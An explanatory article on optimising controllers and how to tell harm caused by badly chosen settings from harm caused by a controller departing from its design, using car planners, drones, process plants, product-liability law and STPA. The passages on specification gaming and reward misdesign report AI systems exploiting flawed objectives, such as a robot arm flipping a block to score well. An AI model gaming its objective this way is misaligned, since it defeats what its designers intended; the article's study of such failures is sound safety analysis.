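# When automated optimising controllers cause harm: badly chosen parameters or unexpected controller behaviour

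## What is an optimising controller, and what do people set in it?

An optimising controller is a device or program that repeatedly observes a system and picks the action that scores best on a stated objective. Such controllers keep a car at a safe distance from the one ahead, hold a refinery column at its temperature and feed a large share order into the market in small pieces. People write the objective and choose the numbers in it. If a controller does harm, the cause may be those numbers (a parameter failure) or a departure from the controller's design (a controller failure).

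All of these controllers are based on feedback, which FBSwiki's *Introduction*, part of the online companion to a control textbook, defines as two or more systems connected so that each influences the other. When the connections form a cycle, engineers call it a closed loop. In cruise control, for example, the controller acts on the car, the car's speed changes, and the new speed goes back into the controller. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois compare this with an open-loop version, which would calculate the throttle angle for the desired speed in advance and would miss that speed whenever the car carried extra passengers, climbed a hill or met a headwind. The closed-loop version measures the speed and adjusts the throttle according to the error, which is the difference between the desired and measured speeds, so it can correct for a hill without any information about it.

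### One cycle of the loop

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second, 40 metres behind another that is doing 26. The controller measures both speeds and the gap, then predicts the result of each available action. In five seconds, the gap will shrink to 20 metres if the car holds its speed, but only to 32.5 metres if it brakes gently, at 1 metre per second squared. The controller scores both outcomes, with penalties for a short gap and for lost speed, and sends the command with the lower total penalty to the engine or brakes. A fraction of a second later, after the last command and the driver in front have both affected the gap, it measures again and repeats the calculation.

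The controller plans five seconds ahead but uses only the first instant of the plan. *MPC Part I*, a set of lecture slides by Jones, Borrelli and Morari (2015), explains why with a racing car. The optimiser computes the fastest path that stays on the road and avoids the other cars. The car carries out the first action, and then the optimiser plans again, because there may be a car around the corner that nobody could see before. Engineers call this method model predictive control, or MPC. They also call it receding horizon control, because the stretch of future the controller considers keeps shifting forward (*Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Damping IBR-Induced SSOs*, a 2026 paper on power grids).

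### The numbers people choose

The most familiar setting is the *target value*, which the controller steers towards. In an example from a control textbook published by Pearson, the air outside a house is at 50°F and the thermostat setting jumps from 55°F to 65°F at six in the morning. The furnace warms the house to 65°F, and the temperature then cycles around that value.

A *feedback gain* is the size of the correction per unit of error. Someone in a shower who opens the hot tap a quarter-turn for every degree the water is too cold has a high gain. The water takes a few seconds to travel along the pipe, so the shower will probably swing between too hot and too cold.

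*Objective weights* set how much one kind of penalty counts relative to another. A traveller who will pay a £10 toll to save half an hour puts more weight on time than one who takes the back roads. Nav2, a software package for steering mobile robots, has a default weight of 5.0 on the penalty for being away from the goal and 20.0 on the penalty for near collisions. Each weight multiplies a penalty with its own units and typical size, so the weights alone don't show the priorities, and these defaults don't mean that a near collision counts four times as much as being away from the goal.

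A *hard limit* rules actions out altogether, as the speed limiter on a delivery van does. In openpilot, a driver-assistance program, *Source code for selfdrive.controls.lib.longitudinal_planner* contains a table of acceleration caps that falls from 1.6 for a standing car to 0.6 at the highest speed listed. Some limits, however, can be broken. *Review on model predictive control* (Schwenzer, Ay and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes limits on the controller's commands, which usually reflect what a valve or motor can physically do, from limits on the result, which are often only goals. If a disturbance makes the intended result impossible, a strict limit leaves the optimiser with no permitted action. Designers therefore let the controller break the limit but add a penalty for doing so, and the review reports that every commercial package for linear MPC does this, so an operator who believes they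 have set a limit on temperature may really have set a weight.

A *threshold* is a value at which a behaviour switches on or off, such as the light level at which a car's headlights come on by themselves. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) introduced PDM-Closed, a car planner with a threshold for emergency braking. According to *LLM-Assist* (2024), which builds on PDM-Closed, the planner brakes hard if even its best-scoring path would end in a collision within 2 seconds.

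The last setting is the *prediction horizon*, the length of future that enters the score. The controller ignores anything that happens after it. Schwenzer and colleagues' working rule is that the horizon must be long enough to contain the effect of a change in the command. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024), which tested planners on rare situations, shows the harm a short horizon can do. PDM-Closed had the best overall score, 42%, but with jaywalkers it did worse than the much simpler car-following rule it builds on. One difference the paper points to is that PDM-Closed evaluates its speed profiles over only 2.0 seconds.

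### The general form

Most of these settings have a place in one formula:

choose u to minimise J(u) = w₁C₁(u) + w₂C₂(u) + … + wₙCₙ(u), subject to u ∈ U

Here u is a candidate plan, a list of commands for the next H time steps, and H is the prediction horizon. Each of the n C terms is one kind of predicted cost, such as distance from the target, discomfort or risk of collision, added up over those steps. Each w is the weight on the cost beside it, and J is the weighted total, which the controller is designed to minimise. U is the set of plans that respect the hard limits, and "u ∈ U" means that the plan must belong to that set. To calculate a plan's costs, the controller also needs a model, a set of equations that predicts how the system will respond. The target is part of the costs, while a threshold is usually separate from the formula and overrides it.

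For the car from earlier, let the target gap be 35 metres, let C₁ be the shortfall from that target after five seconds and let C₂ be the speed lost by then. Holding speed gives a shortfall of 15 metres and loses no speed. Gentle braking gives a shortfall of 2.5 metres and loses 5 metres per second. With both weights at 1, the weighted total is 15 for holding speed and 7.5 for braking, so the car brakes. If someone lowers the weight on the gap to 0.3, the totals are 4.5 for holding speed and 5.75 for braking, so the car holds its speed. The choice changes at a weight of 0.4. If someone returns the weight to 1 but cuts the horizon to one second, neither action brings the gap below 35 metres in that time. Braking still loses speed, so the car holds its speed for now, whatever the weight on the gap.

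Some designers have the controller maximise a score instead of minimising a cost, which only reverses the signs. *Planning by Simulation* (2024) uses such a score for a self-driving car, with a weight of 1.0 on speed and negative weights on jerky acceleration (−0.01), jerky steering (−1.5), hard acceleration or braking (−1.0) and collision risk (−14.0). The paper describes these weights as "set by convention". *Mosaic* (2026), a framework for combining car planners, goes beyond a plain sum. It takes a weighted average of progress, time to collision and comfort, then applies a multiplicative gate, so that a bad result on one count can cancel good results on the others.

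### From the thermostat to the central bank

A thermostat is a minimal example of a closed loop with a number that people set, the target temperature. It turns the furnace on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm. This can be described as choosing whichever action brings the temperature closer to the target, but the thermostat optimises only in a loose sense, because it doesn't score its options or predict their results.

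Cruise control commonly uses a PID controller, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. The command is a sum of three parts:

u = k_p × (error now) + k_i × (error accumulated so far) + k_d × (rate at which the error is changing)

Each k is a gain. FBSwiki explains that the proportional term pushes against the error but does not remove it on its own. Suppose the gain is 2% of throttle for each km/h of error, and climbing a hill takes 10% more throttle. The proportional term adds that 10% only when the car is 5 km/h too slow, so the car settles at 5 km/h below the set speed. The integral term keeps growing while any error remains, and eventually removes it. The derivative term responds to where the error is heading.

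PID control does not search through candidate actions either. It is connected to the formula because, for a system with a linear model, squared costs and no hard limits, the minimisation can be solved on paper, and the best command is a fixed gain times the deviation from the target. Engineers can then optimise once, in advance, and install only the gain. MPC optimises again at every step, so it can respect limits and act before an error appears. Schwenzer and colleagues trace MPC to the petrochemical industry of the late 1970s and report that its founders thought classic control was good enough for 90% of problems. MPC also depends on its model. *Comparing Model-based Control Strategies for a Quadruple Tank System* (2025) notes that a mismatch between model and plant can leave an MPC system settled away from its target, an offset that the integral term in PID normally removes.

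A car's trajectory planner fits the formula most directly. At each time step, PDM-Closed generates 15 candidate paths and simulates each one, assuming that everything within 50 metres keeps its current velocity. It then scores the paths for traffic rules, progress and comfort, and picks the one with the best score. The teacher planner in *QuAD* (2024) has separate costs for collisions, following distance, harsh acceleration, straying from the centreline, slow progress, speeding and leaving the lane, all with hand-tuned weights.

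In a trade-execution algorithm, the system under control is a market. A fund that sells a million shares at once will push the price down, but spreading the sale over days risks an unrelated fall in the price. The algorithm can minimise the expected cost of moving the price plus a weight times the risk of waiting. The trader sets that weight and hard limits, such as a lowest acceptable price or a maximum share of the market's trading volume. The algorithm's own sales affect the prices it measures later.

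An automatic interest-rate rule is closer to the proportional term of a PID controller. The best-known, the Taylor rule, sets the central bank's interest rate at inflation, plus 2, plus half the amount by which inflation exceeds a 2% target, plus half the percentage by which the economy's output exceeds its sustainable level. With inflation at 4% and output at its sustainable level, the rate is 7%. The 2% inflation figure is a target and the halves are gains. Economists can choose the gains by minimising a weighted sum of inflation misses and output swings, in which case the optimising again happens in advance. Central banks consult such rules but make the decisions themselves.

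### Simple, and still hard to predict

A *simple optimiser* is an optimising controller that has few settings, does no learning, and uses an objective and decision rule that people wrote. How few is a matter of degree, but PDM-Closed clearly qualifies, because a patient person with the source code could work through one of its decisions by hand. The planners in *QuAD* that learn to imitate the hand-tuned teacher do not qualify. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a mixed case. The minimisation in its MPC controller is still simple, but a language model, not a person, sets each weight to a whole number from 0 to 10 after reading a request about how the car should drive.

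Someone who can check one of a controller's decisions may still be unable to predict a thousand in a row, because each decision changes the situation that the next one starts from. Suppose a heater uses a simple rule that corrects the temperature in every cycle by 1.5 times the error, where 1.5 is the gain. If the room starts 10 degrees off, the error goes 10, −5, 2.5, −1.25 and dies away. Now suppose the thermometer lags by one cycle, so that each correction is based on the previous cycle's error, and the room was also 10 degrees off in the cycle before. The error then goes 10, −5, −20, −12.5, 17.5, 36.25, and its swings keep growing. For the error to die away, the gain has to be below 2 without the lag and below 1 with it.

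A controller that optimises over a finite horizon can pick the best plan at every step and still drive a stable system into growing swings. Lengthening the horizon sometimes fixes this. People around the controller also respond to what it does. For example, drivers brake and traders withdraw their offers. The best-scoring action may also be one that nobody anticipated. In one of the rare-situation tests, PDM-Closed avoided hitting pedestrians by swerving around them at high speed, which would be hard to foresee from its scoring rule.

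A setting that looks wrong can also work well because of the controller's surroundings. instrumentation.co.za's *Control loop* (2017), an article by a specialist in tuning industrial controllers, describes a flow controller on a distillation column whose valve was about seven times too large and kept sticking. Someone had given the controller a very high gain, which made the loop unstable by the usual standards and kept the valve in constant small motion. The flow stayed close enough to its target for good temperature control, which the specialist judged normal tuning would not have achieved.

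## What does it mean to blame the settings rather than the controller?

Blaming the settings for a harm involves claiming that a perfectly working controller with the same settings would have done the same harm, and that different settings, which somebody was free to choose, would have prevented it. Blaming the controller involves claiming that it did something its design and settings did not call for. These are all claims about what would have happened otherwise, so an investigator can't settle them by looking for settings that seem odd, as the very high gain on the distillation column did even though it caused no harm.

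### An invented crash

Imagine a planner for a self-driving car that gives each possible path a cost:

cost = 50 × damage score + delay cost

The damage score estimates how much harm a collision with the object ahead would do, from 0 for a plastic bag to 1 for a concrete wall. The planner looks it up in a table by object type. Driving on causes no delay, and stopping short of the object has a delay penalty of 8. The car's engineers chose the 50, the 8 and every score in the table, and they can change any of them without rewriting the program.

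One evening there is a wooden post in the lane, and the table lists posts at 0.1. The penalty for driving through the post is 50 × 0.1 = 5 and the penalty for stopping is 8, so the car drives into the post. Every part of the car is working. The planner stops only for objects listed above 0.16, because 50 × 0.16 = 8. The engineers could have prevented the crash by listing posts above 0.16, raising the weight from 50 to more than 80, or lowering the penalty for stopping below 5.

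Now suppose the table lists posts at 1. Driving through the post costs 50 and stopping still costs 8, so the car should stop. However, the solver, the part of the program that searches for the lowest-cost path, runs out of time and returns the first path on its list. That path goes straight ahead, and the car hits the post just as hard. A higher weight would have made no difference, because the solver never finished comparing the costs. This time the engineers need to repair the solver instead of correcting a number. The example is invented, but in 2024 a driverless taxi hit a utility pole after its software gave the pole a low damage score.

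### Four definitions

The *reference behaviour* is what the controller would have done in the actual situation if it had faultlessly executed its stated design with the settings in use. For the invented planner, this is hitting the post if the table lists posts at 0.1, and stopping if it lists them at 1. "Faultless" describes only the execution, so the reference behaviour of a bad design can be terrible.

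A *parameter failure* is harm that the reference behaviour would also have caused and that another permitted setting would have avoided, like the crash with posts at 0.1. A *controller failure* is harm that happened because the controller departed from its reference behaviour, like the crash with posts at 1. A *design failure* is harm that the reference behaviour would also have caused and that no permitted setting would have avoided. Suppose the post stands just beyond a blind bend, and the planner has no setting that makes the car slow down for bends. With any permitted setting, the car would detect the post too late to stop.

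Computer scientists have developed similar tests. *Program Actions as Actual Causes* (2015) describes one by Gössler and colleagues for systems with several components. They take the log of each faulty component's actions, keep the part that met the component's specification and replace the rest with correct behaviour. If the violation disappears, the faulty components were a necessary cause of it. Their later versions also replace whatever the faulty behaviour affected elsewhere in the system, which matters in a closed loop. If the car had braked for the post, the driver behind would have reacted too, so an investigator who replays the crash in simulation has to include that reaction.

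*Causality in Configurable Software Systems* (Dubslaff and Baier, 2022) applies the same kind of reasoning to the options a user can select in a program. Its method identifies the options, and the interactions between options, that cause a defect. Interactions also matter in the invented planner. A weight of 50, a score of 0.1 and a delay cost of 8 might each be reasonable when combined with other values, but together they send the car into a post. Changing any one of them far enough would prevent the collision.

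### Dividing up the harm

An accident can be partly the fault of the settings and partly the fault of the controller. If the harm has a single unit, such as the repair bill, it can be divided like this:

harm done − best-setting harm = (harm done − reference harm) + (reference harm − best-setting harm)

The reference harm is the harm the reference behaviour would have caused. The best-setting harm is the harm a faultless controller would have caused with the best permitted settings. The equation is always true because the reference harm cancels out, and it is useful because only one thing differs within each bracket. The controller's share (harm done − reference harm) compares the real controller with a faultless one that has the same settings, while the settings' share (reference harm − best-setting harm) compares two faultless controllers with different settings.

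Suppose a crash does £10,000 of damage. A faultless controller with the same settings would have braked too late and done £4,000 of damage, and one with the best permitted settings would have done £1,000. The controller's share is then £6,000 and the settings' share is £3,000. No permitted setting would have avoided the remaining £1,000.

The table applies the equation to four versions of the invented crash, in which hitting the post costs £10,000 and stopping does no harm.

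| Listed score and solver | Harm done | Reference harm | Best-setting harm | Controller's share | Settings' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, solver works | £10,000 | £10,000 | £0 | £0 | £10,000 |
| 1, solver times out and drives on | £10,000 | £0 | £0 | £10,000 | £0 |
| 0.1, solver times out and drives on | £10,000 | £10,000 | £0 | £0 | £10,000 |
| 0.1, solver times out and stops | £0 | £10,000 | £0 | −£10,000 | £10,000 |

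In the bottom row, the first path on the solver's list happens to be a stop. The controller's share is negative because its fault prevented a crash that the settings would have caused. The settings' share can't be negative if the settings in force are permitted, because the best permitted settings are at least as good as the ones in force.

The row above it, where the settings are bad and the solver also drives on, is harder. The equation attributes the whole crash to the settings, since a working solver would have hit the post too. Yet correcting the settings alone would not have prevented the crash. If the equation corrected the settings before the solver, it would attribute the whole crash to the controller. *Causality Analysis for Concurrent Reactive Systems (Extended Abstract)* (2019) separates two questions about any group of faulty components: whether their correct behaviour would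 have been enough to prevent the failure, and whether their faulty behaviour was enough to cause it even if everything else had worked. Here, either fault was enough to cause the crash and correcting only one would not have prevented it, so the engineers have to fix both.

The best settings for one accident may be bad overall. With a weight of 90, the car would have stopped for the post, but it would also stop for anything else that scores above about 0.09. A car that stops for litter in fast traffic is likely to be hit from behind. So a large settings' share in one accident shows that the settings were a cause, but not that the engineers chose them carelessly. To judge the choice, an investigator could use the same equation with harms averaged over all the situations the engineers should have expected.

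### Surprise is a separate matter

Unexpected behaviour does not always mean the controller failed, because a controller can follow its settings exactly and still surprise its designers. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects around 60 cases of AI systems that satisfied their stated objective without doing what the designers wanted. In one case, a robot arm was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and was scored on the height of the red block's bottom face. It turned the red block upside down instead. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such behaviour to a badly specified task rather than a flaw in the algorithm. Most of these systems learn, but a simple optimiser can also surprise people, as PDM-Closed did when it swerved around pedestrians at high speed.

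Surprises can also be welcome. In a game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo astonished experts with its 37th move, which proved pivotal. Krakovna and colleagues place the Lego trick and the Go move on one spectrum and say they have no objective way to distinguish between such solutions. Controller failures can also be predictable, as when a technician has to restart the same frozen controller every Monday. Surprise is a good reason to investigate, but it shows only that people failed to predict the behaviour. Only a comparison with the reference behaviour can show whether the controller departed from its design.

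Krakovna and colleagues also point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slight mistake in the objective, while a weaker one never finds it and stays closer to what the designer wanted. A weak algorithm can therefore hide a bad setting for years, until someone upgrades it. The accident that follows will look like the new algorithm's fault, even if that algorithm is working perfectly.

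### Older versions of the distinction

Engineers have long separated verification from validation. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits Barry Boehm (1984) with the usual summary, that verification means asking "am I building the product right?" and validation means asking "am I building the right product?" In *Product Validation*, a section of NASA's systems engineering handbook, verification checks every "shall" statement in the requirements, while validation checks that the system works as its users expect in its intended environment. NASA warns that systems sometimes pass verification and then fail validation. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) similarly says that a service fails either because it does not comply with its specification or because the specification did not adequately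 describe what the system was for.

Verification should catch the faults behind controller failures. Parameter failures and design failures are both matters for validation, so the older distinction between verification and validation does not separate a wrong number from a wrong design.

The car industry has a standard for each side. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, meaning faults that make a car deviate from its intended function, and assumes that the function itself is safe. Its complement, ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022), covers hazards in cars without such faults. The cause may be a gap in the specification, a technical limitation or a driver who expects something different from what the developer intended. One of the standard's examples is a cruise control that leaves the car too close to the one ahead because the following distance was incompletely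 specified. A resulting crash would be a parameter failure if a permitted setting gives a safe distance, and a design failure if none does.

The solver that runs out of time is harder to classify. ISO lists "limited calculation performance" among the technical limitations that ISO 21448 covers, so a timeout may not count as a malfunction. ISO acknowledges that the problems covered by ISO 21448 could be seen as systematic faults, but keeps them separate because they need different remedies. Under the four definitions, the classification depends on what the specification requires. If it requires the optimal path every time, the timeout departs from the specification and the crash is a controller failure. If it states that the planner returns the first path on its list after a tenth of a second, the crash is reference behaviour. It is then a parameter failure if the engineers could have prevented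 it by allowing more time, and a design failure if no permitted setting would have helped.

American product-liability law comes closest to the four definitions. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a law textbook chapter, reproduces the categories that the American Law Institute adopted in 1998. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting it makes the product not reasonably safe. Inadequate instructions or warnings are a separate category.

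A 2007 Texas case shows why it matters whether a product departed from its specifications. Tiburicio Ledesma lost control of a nearly new Ford pickup and hit two parked cars. Ledesma blamed a drive shaft that came loose, while Ford argued that the collision had knocked it loose. The jury found a manufacturing defect and awarded $215,380. The Supreme Court of Texas ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not asked the jury whether the truck deviated from Ford's specifications. Without that question, the jurors might have been blaming the truck's design, and a design claim requires proof of a safer alternative.

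A manufacturing defect thus resembles a controller failure, and the "reasonable alternative design" corresponds to "another permitted setting". The match is imperfect because an alternative design can go beyond the settings the product offers and because the legal test, unlike the definition of a parameter failure, also depends on what was foreseeable and reasonable.

The departure test also fails if the specification describes an outcome. *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, by the law professor Mark Geistfeld in The ALI Adviser, compares an airbag with the safety measures in AI systems. An airbag's design specifies the physical triggers that should set it off, so an airbag can meet its design and still leave a passenger injured. The goal of an AI safety measure may be "do not crash", which makes every crash a departure from what the developer intended, however good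 the system is. Similarly, if the invented planner's specification were only "never hit a post", both crashes would be controller failures, and nobody could blame the score of 0.1. We can draw the distinction only if the specification describes how the controller chooses, including the formula and its numbers.

European law largely does not distinguish between bad settings and a faulty controller. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, but not merely because a better product exists. The injured person normally has to prove the defect, but courts presume one if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage in ordinary use. A claimant may therefore find it easier to win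 after a visible breakdown than after a crash in which the car followed its settings exactly.

### Leveson's objection

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, of MIT, argues that accidents often happen without any component failing. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) writes that software causes losses by doing exactly what its developers intended in a system where that behaviour is unsafe, not by wearing out or breaking as a valve does. Anyone who sorts accidents by the component that failed will misread these cases. Similarly, Thomas (2024) argues in *STPA Introduction* that methods that trace chains of failures leave out harm caused by specified behaviour, because they define each event as a deviation from that behaviour.

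*Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) gives the example of Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. As it descended, its legs unfolded as planned. Sensors in its footpads detected vibration within their design specification and sent the computer a momentary signal, as required. The computer shut down the descent engines, as specified. The lander fell to the surface at about 80 km/h and was lost.

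Leveson's example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Workers were restarting the plant after maintenance and warming a reactor with ethylbenzene, which reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. When the liquid in a connected vessel rose too high, an automatic protection system closed the outlet to the flare to keep liquid out. This also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose too fast for the relief devices. The protective equipment worked as designed until the reactor burst. Earlier tests had shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, but its composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them.

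Leveson's alternative theory, STAMP, treats safety as a control problem. A system's controllers, which include programs, operators, managers and regulators, have to enforce safety constraints, such as a maximum pressure. Each controller acts on a process model, its picture of the system's current state, which feedback keeps up to date. An accident happens when the interactions between the parts break a constraint, whether or not any part has failed. In STPA, a hazard analysis method based on STAMP, analysts list the losses they want to prevent, draw the control loops, identify commands that could be dangerous and work out what could lead to each one.

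The best reply is that parameter failures and design failures don't require anything to break. In Thomas's account of Mars Polar Lander, shutting down the engines was the reference behaviour, so the loss was not a controller failure. If engineers could have set how long a signal had to last before it counted as a touchdown, and a longer time would have saved the lander, the loss was a parameter failure. Otherwise it was a design failure.

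The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) makes a similar distinction. It lists flawed implementation of a specified control algorithm separately from a flawed specified algorithm, and also lists algorithms that become inadequate as conditions change. It explains that the gains in a PID controller represent beliefs about how the controlled process behaves, and that the controller may give unsafe commands if those beliefs are wrong. On this view, a bad gain is a mistaken belief about the process, so a gain that suits one plant can be dangerous in another.

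The objection is partly right. Leveson complains that most accident reports label the software and human "failures" and stop there. Calling Moerdijk a design failure would not explain why nobody retested the catalyst, or why inexperienced operators wrote the instructions for the restart. The labels help engineers decide whether to change a number, repair a program or redesign a system, but they do not explain how the organisation came to need the change.

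### Permitted to whom?

Whether a crash is a parameter failure or a design failure depends on which parameter changes count as permitted. With posts listed at 0.1 and the other numbers fixed, the invented planner stops only if the weight is above 80. The crash is therefore a parameter failure if the manual allows weights from 10 to 100, but a design failure if it allows only 10 to 60, even though the car and the road are the same in both cases.

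Whether harm counts as a parameter failure can also depend on which settings a person can change. A developer can quickly edit the acceleration caps in openpilot's source code, while a driver who has only the ordinary menus can't change them. Harm from a bad cap could therefore be a parameter failure for the developer and a design failure for the driver. At Moerdijk, the automated control system was configured for normal operation and did not stop the process when pressure and temperature became unsafe. If the plant's engineers could have added a stop through the ordinary configuration, and it would have acted in time, the explosion was a parameter failure from their point of view, but not from that of the operators on shift, who had no such setting.

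Blaming the settings lets manufacturers shift responsibility to their customers. A company that lets customers set the weight anywhere from 0 to 1,000 can describe almost any crash as the customer's parameter failure, even if it never explained which values were safe. Investigators can guard against this by using the permitted range in the specification at the time of the accident, and by identifying who had the authority and information to choose a better value.

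## How do badly chosen settings cause harm, and how common is it?

A bad setting can look reasonable in a settings file, because its safety depends on the machine and on the other numbers around it.

### Six ways for a setting to be wrong

A badly chosen weight in a scoring formula can rank a worse outcome above a better one. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined formulas that researchers had used to train self-driving cars. One, from the driving simulator CARLA, gives the car 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 times the collision damage, which runs from 0 for none to 1 for a total wreck. A car therefore loses only as many points for the damage from a total wreck as it earns by moving 0.02 millimetres. On a one-kilometre route, a car that crashes halfway scores about 500, while a car that stays parked scores 0.

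A threshold that is too low or too high can cause harm. Many driving systems use the time to collision, which is the gap to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes scores that penalise a car only when this time falls below a critical value. Suppose an emergency brake engages when the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds, and slows the car at 8 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second, the car starts braking 30 metres from a stationary obstacle and stops in 25 metres. At 30 metres per second, it starts braking 45 metres away but needs 56 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 13 metres per second. A threshold of 5 seconds would prevent that crash, but the car would also brake hard for vehicles that were about to turn off the road, and the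 driver behind might not react in time.

A permitted range can include unstable values. Suppose the manual for the heater described earlier allows any gain below 2, whether or not the thermometer lags. That limit is safe only without the lag, so an owner whose thermometer lags can follow the manual by choosing a gain of 1.5 and get temperature swings that keep growing.

A number can be in the wrong unit. *Understanding Misconfigurations in ROS* (Canelas, Fonseca and Schmerl, 2024) examines mistakes in the Robot Operating System, a popular open-source framework for building robot software from ready-made components. In one example, a component sends a turning speed in radians per second to another that expects degrees per second. A radian is about 57 degrees, so the robot turns about 57 times too slowly. Any resulting harm is a parameter failure if an engineer entered the value in the wrong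 unit in a settings file, and a controller failure if the program left out a conversion that the design called for.

A default can be dangerous because nobody chose it for the particular machine. Canelas and colleagues found developers relying on default PID gains that did not suit their robots. They also describe how misspelling a setting's name can leave the default in place by accident, because the component ignores that line, often without a warning. The settings file still shows the intended value, so an investigator has to check the value that the running controller used.

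Finally, two values that have to agree may not. One robot in the same study had a pair of cameras and a viewer that needed matching left and right images, plus a third image that the software computed from them. The computation was so slow that newer pictures had pushed the original left and right images out of a fixed-length queue by the time it finished, and the viewer could not find a matching set. A longer queue or slower cameras would have solved the problem, so neither the queue length nor the camera speed was wrong on its own. The dispute over losses at Aave, a cryptocurrency lending platform, also involves a mismatched pair of values.

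### Checking the weights on paper

Knox and colleagues devised eight checks for formulas like CARLA's. They wrote the checks for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a high score, called the reward, but the checks also work on the cost formulas of planners that do not learn. The team reviewed 19 papers on self-driving cars and studied 10 in detail.

| Check | Sign of trouble | What Knox and colleagues found |
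|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | The formula rewards a way of driving, such as staying in the middle of the lane, instead of a result | 13 of 19 papers did this |
| Preference order | The formula ranks two trips differently from how people would | 7 of 9 formulas preferred crashing halfway to staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | The formula accepts more risk than people would | All 9 accepted more crashes than the estimate for drunk US drivers aged 16–17 |
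| Loopholes | The car raises its score by driving badly | One racing car kept to the centre of the track at the expense of the best line |
| Missing terms | The formula ignores an outcome that matters, such as passenger comfort | No count |
| Redundant terms | Two terms penalise the same outcome, such as collisions and repair costs | No count |
| Trial and error | Designers adjust the formula until the car behaves well in tests | All 8 teams that described their process did this |
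| Incomplete description | The paper omits details such as the length of a time step or when a trip ends | 9 of 10 papers did this |

A formula that fails any of the top four checks is faulty, while failing one of the others is only a warning. The warning about trial and error is especially relevant to simple optimisers, because people often tune their weights by hand too. If someone adjusts the weights until a car drives well in a few test situations, those weights may have quite different effects in other situations.

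The risk check takes only a little algebra. Isele and colleagues published a formula in 2018 for a car learning to get through junctions. The car loses 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful turn takes 4 seconds, which gives a score of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A car that crashes halfway scores −10 − 0.1 = −10.1. A car that sits still until the 20-second time limit scores −1. If p is the probability of success, driving and staying put have equal scores when:

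p × 0.8 + (1 − p) × (−10.1) = −1

The solution is p = 0.835. The formula therefore ranks driving above waiting even if the car crashes on almost one attempt in six. The turn is about 20 metres long, so this is one collision every 0.11 km.

By the same algebra, if nothing else changes, the collision penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 90,000 for the formula to score waiting higher unless the car can average 1,000 km between collisions. Few people would guess that number, and a penalty of 10 does not look absurd beside a reward of 1.

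The comparison with human drivers is rough because junctions are more dangerous per metre than most roads, Knox and colleagues had to assume the length of several routes, and one of the nine formulas was for a racing game. But these details are too small to explain the gap. Even under the strictest formula, a car would count as acceptable if it crashed about 2,000 times as often as they estimate drunk teenagers do.

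A controller that is still learning to drive may learn never to move if it loses too many points for crashing, so it helps to keep the penalty low early in training. The paper proposes starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. This reason for a low penalty doesn't apply to a planner that does not learn, though its designers still have to check that a high penalty doesn't leave the car stuck at junctions.

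Another suggestion in the paper is to express every outcome in money, so that the terms can be added without arbitrary weights. Some prices already exist. In 2020, for example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million when judging measures that slightly reduce the risk of death. Other outcomes are harder to price, such as leaving a passenger halfway to a pharmacy, where the cost depends on whether the passenger was going for urgent medicine or a snack.

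Three years later, Abouelazm and colleagues found many of the same problems in their review. Many formulas used a single hand-picked penalty for all collisions, so a slow bump counted as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed. They also explained that small penalties for delay can add up to more than the penalty for a crash. If the penalty is 1 point per second for waiting and 100 points for a crash, a car stuck behind an obstacle for more than 100 seconds would have scored better by driving into it. They extended their criticism to the objective functions of conventional planners and called for a standard way to validate them.

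### Searching for unsafe ranges

Algebra is less useful for drones, because the effect of a gain depends on the motors, the wind and dozens of other settings. Researchers have instead searched for dangerous values in simulated flights. Most of this work studies ArduPilot and PX4, two open-source autopilots that many commercial drones use. ArduPilot has 247 adjustable control parameters.

In 2019, Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *RVFUZZER*, presented a tool that changes an autopilot's settings and watches for instability. It flies a simulated four-rotor drone through a short mission and sends the sort of command that an operator would use to change a setting in flight. It then measures the average gap between the state the controller is aiming for, r, and the observed state, x, over a time window of length w:

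deviation = (1/w) ∫ |r(s) − x(s)| ds

The state can be a position, a speed or an angle. If the deviation exceeds a threshold, the tool records the setting as unstable. It also checks whether the controller is aiming for the wrong state, such as a position far from the planned route.

To find the upper edge of the safe range, the tool tries a value halfway between the default and the maximum. If the drone stays stable, the tool tries a higher value next, and if not, a lower one. Each flight halves the remaining interval. The tool finds the lower edge in the same way, then repeats the search with other settings at their lowest, default and highest values. It also adds wind and obstacles that force sharp turns, since a setting that works in calm air may fail in a gust.

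The search found 89 bugs, 87 of them new. In 63 cases, the autopilot accepted values outside the documented range. If the specification says the autopilot rejects such values, a resulting crash is a controller failure. In the other 26 cases, the documented range included values that made the drone unstable. A crash in one of those cases is a parameter failure, provided another value in the range would have kept the drone in the air. Kim and colleagues attribute the bad ranges to developers who set one fixed range for each parameter without allowing for different hardware, other settings or the weather.

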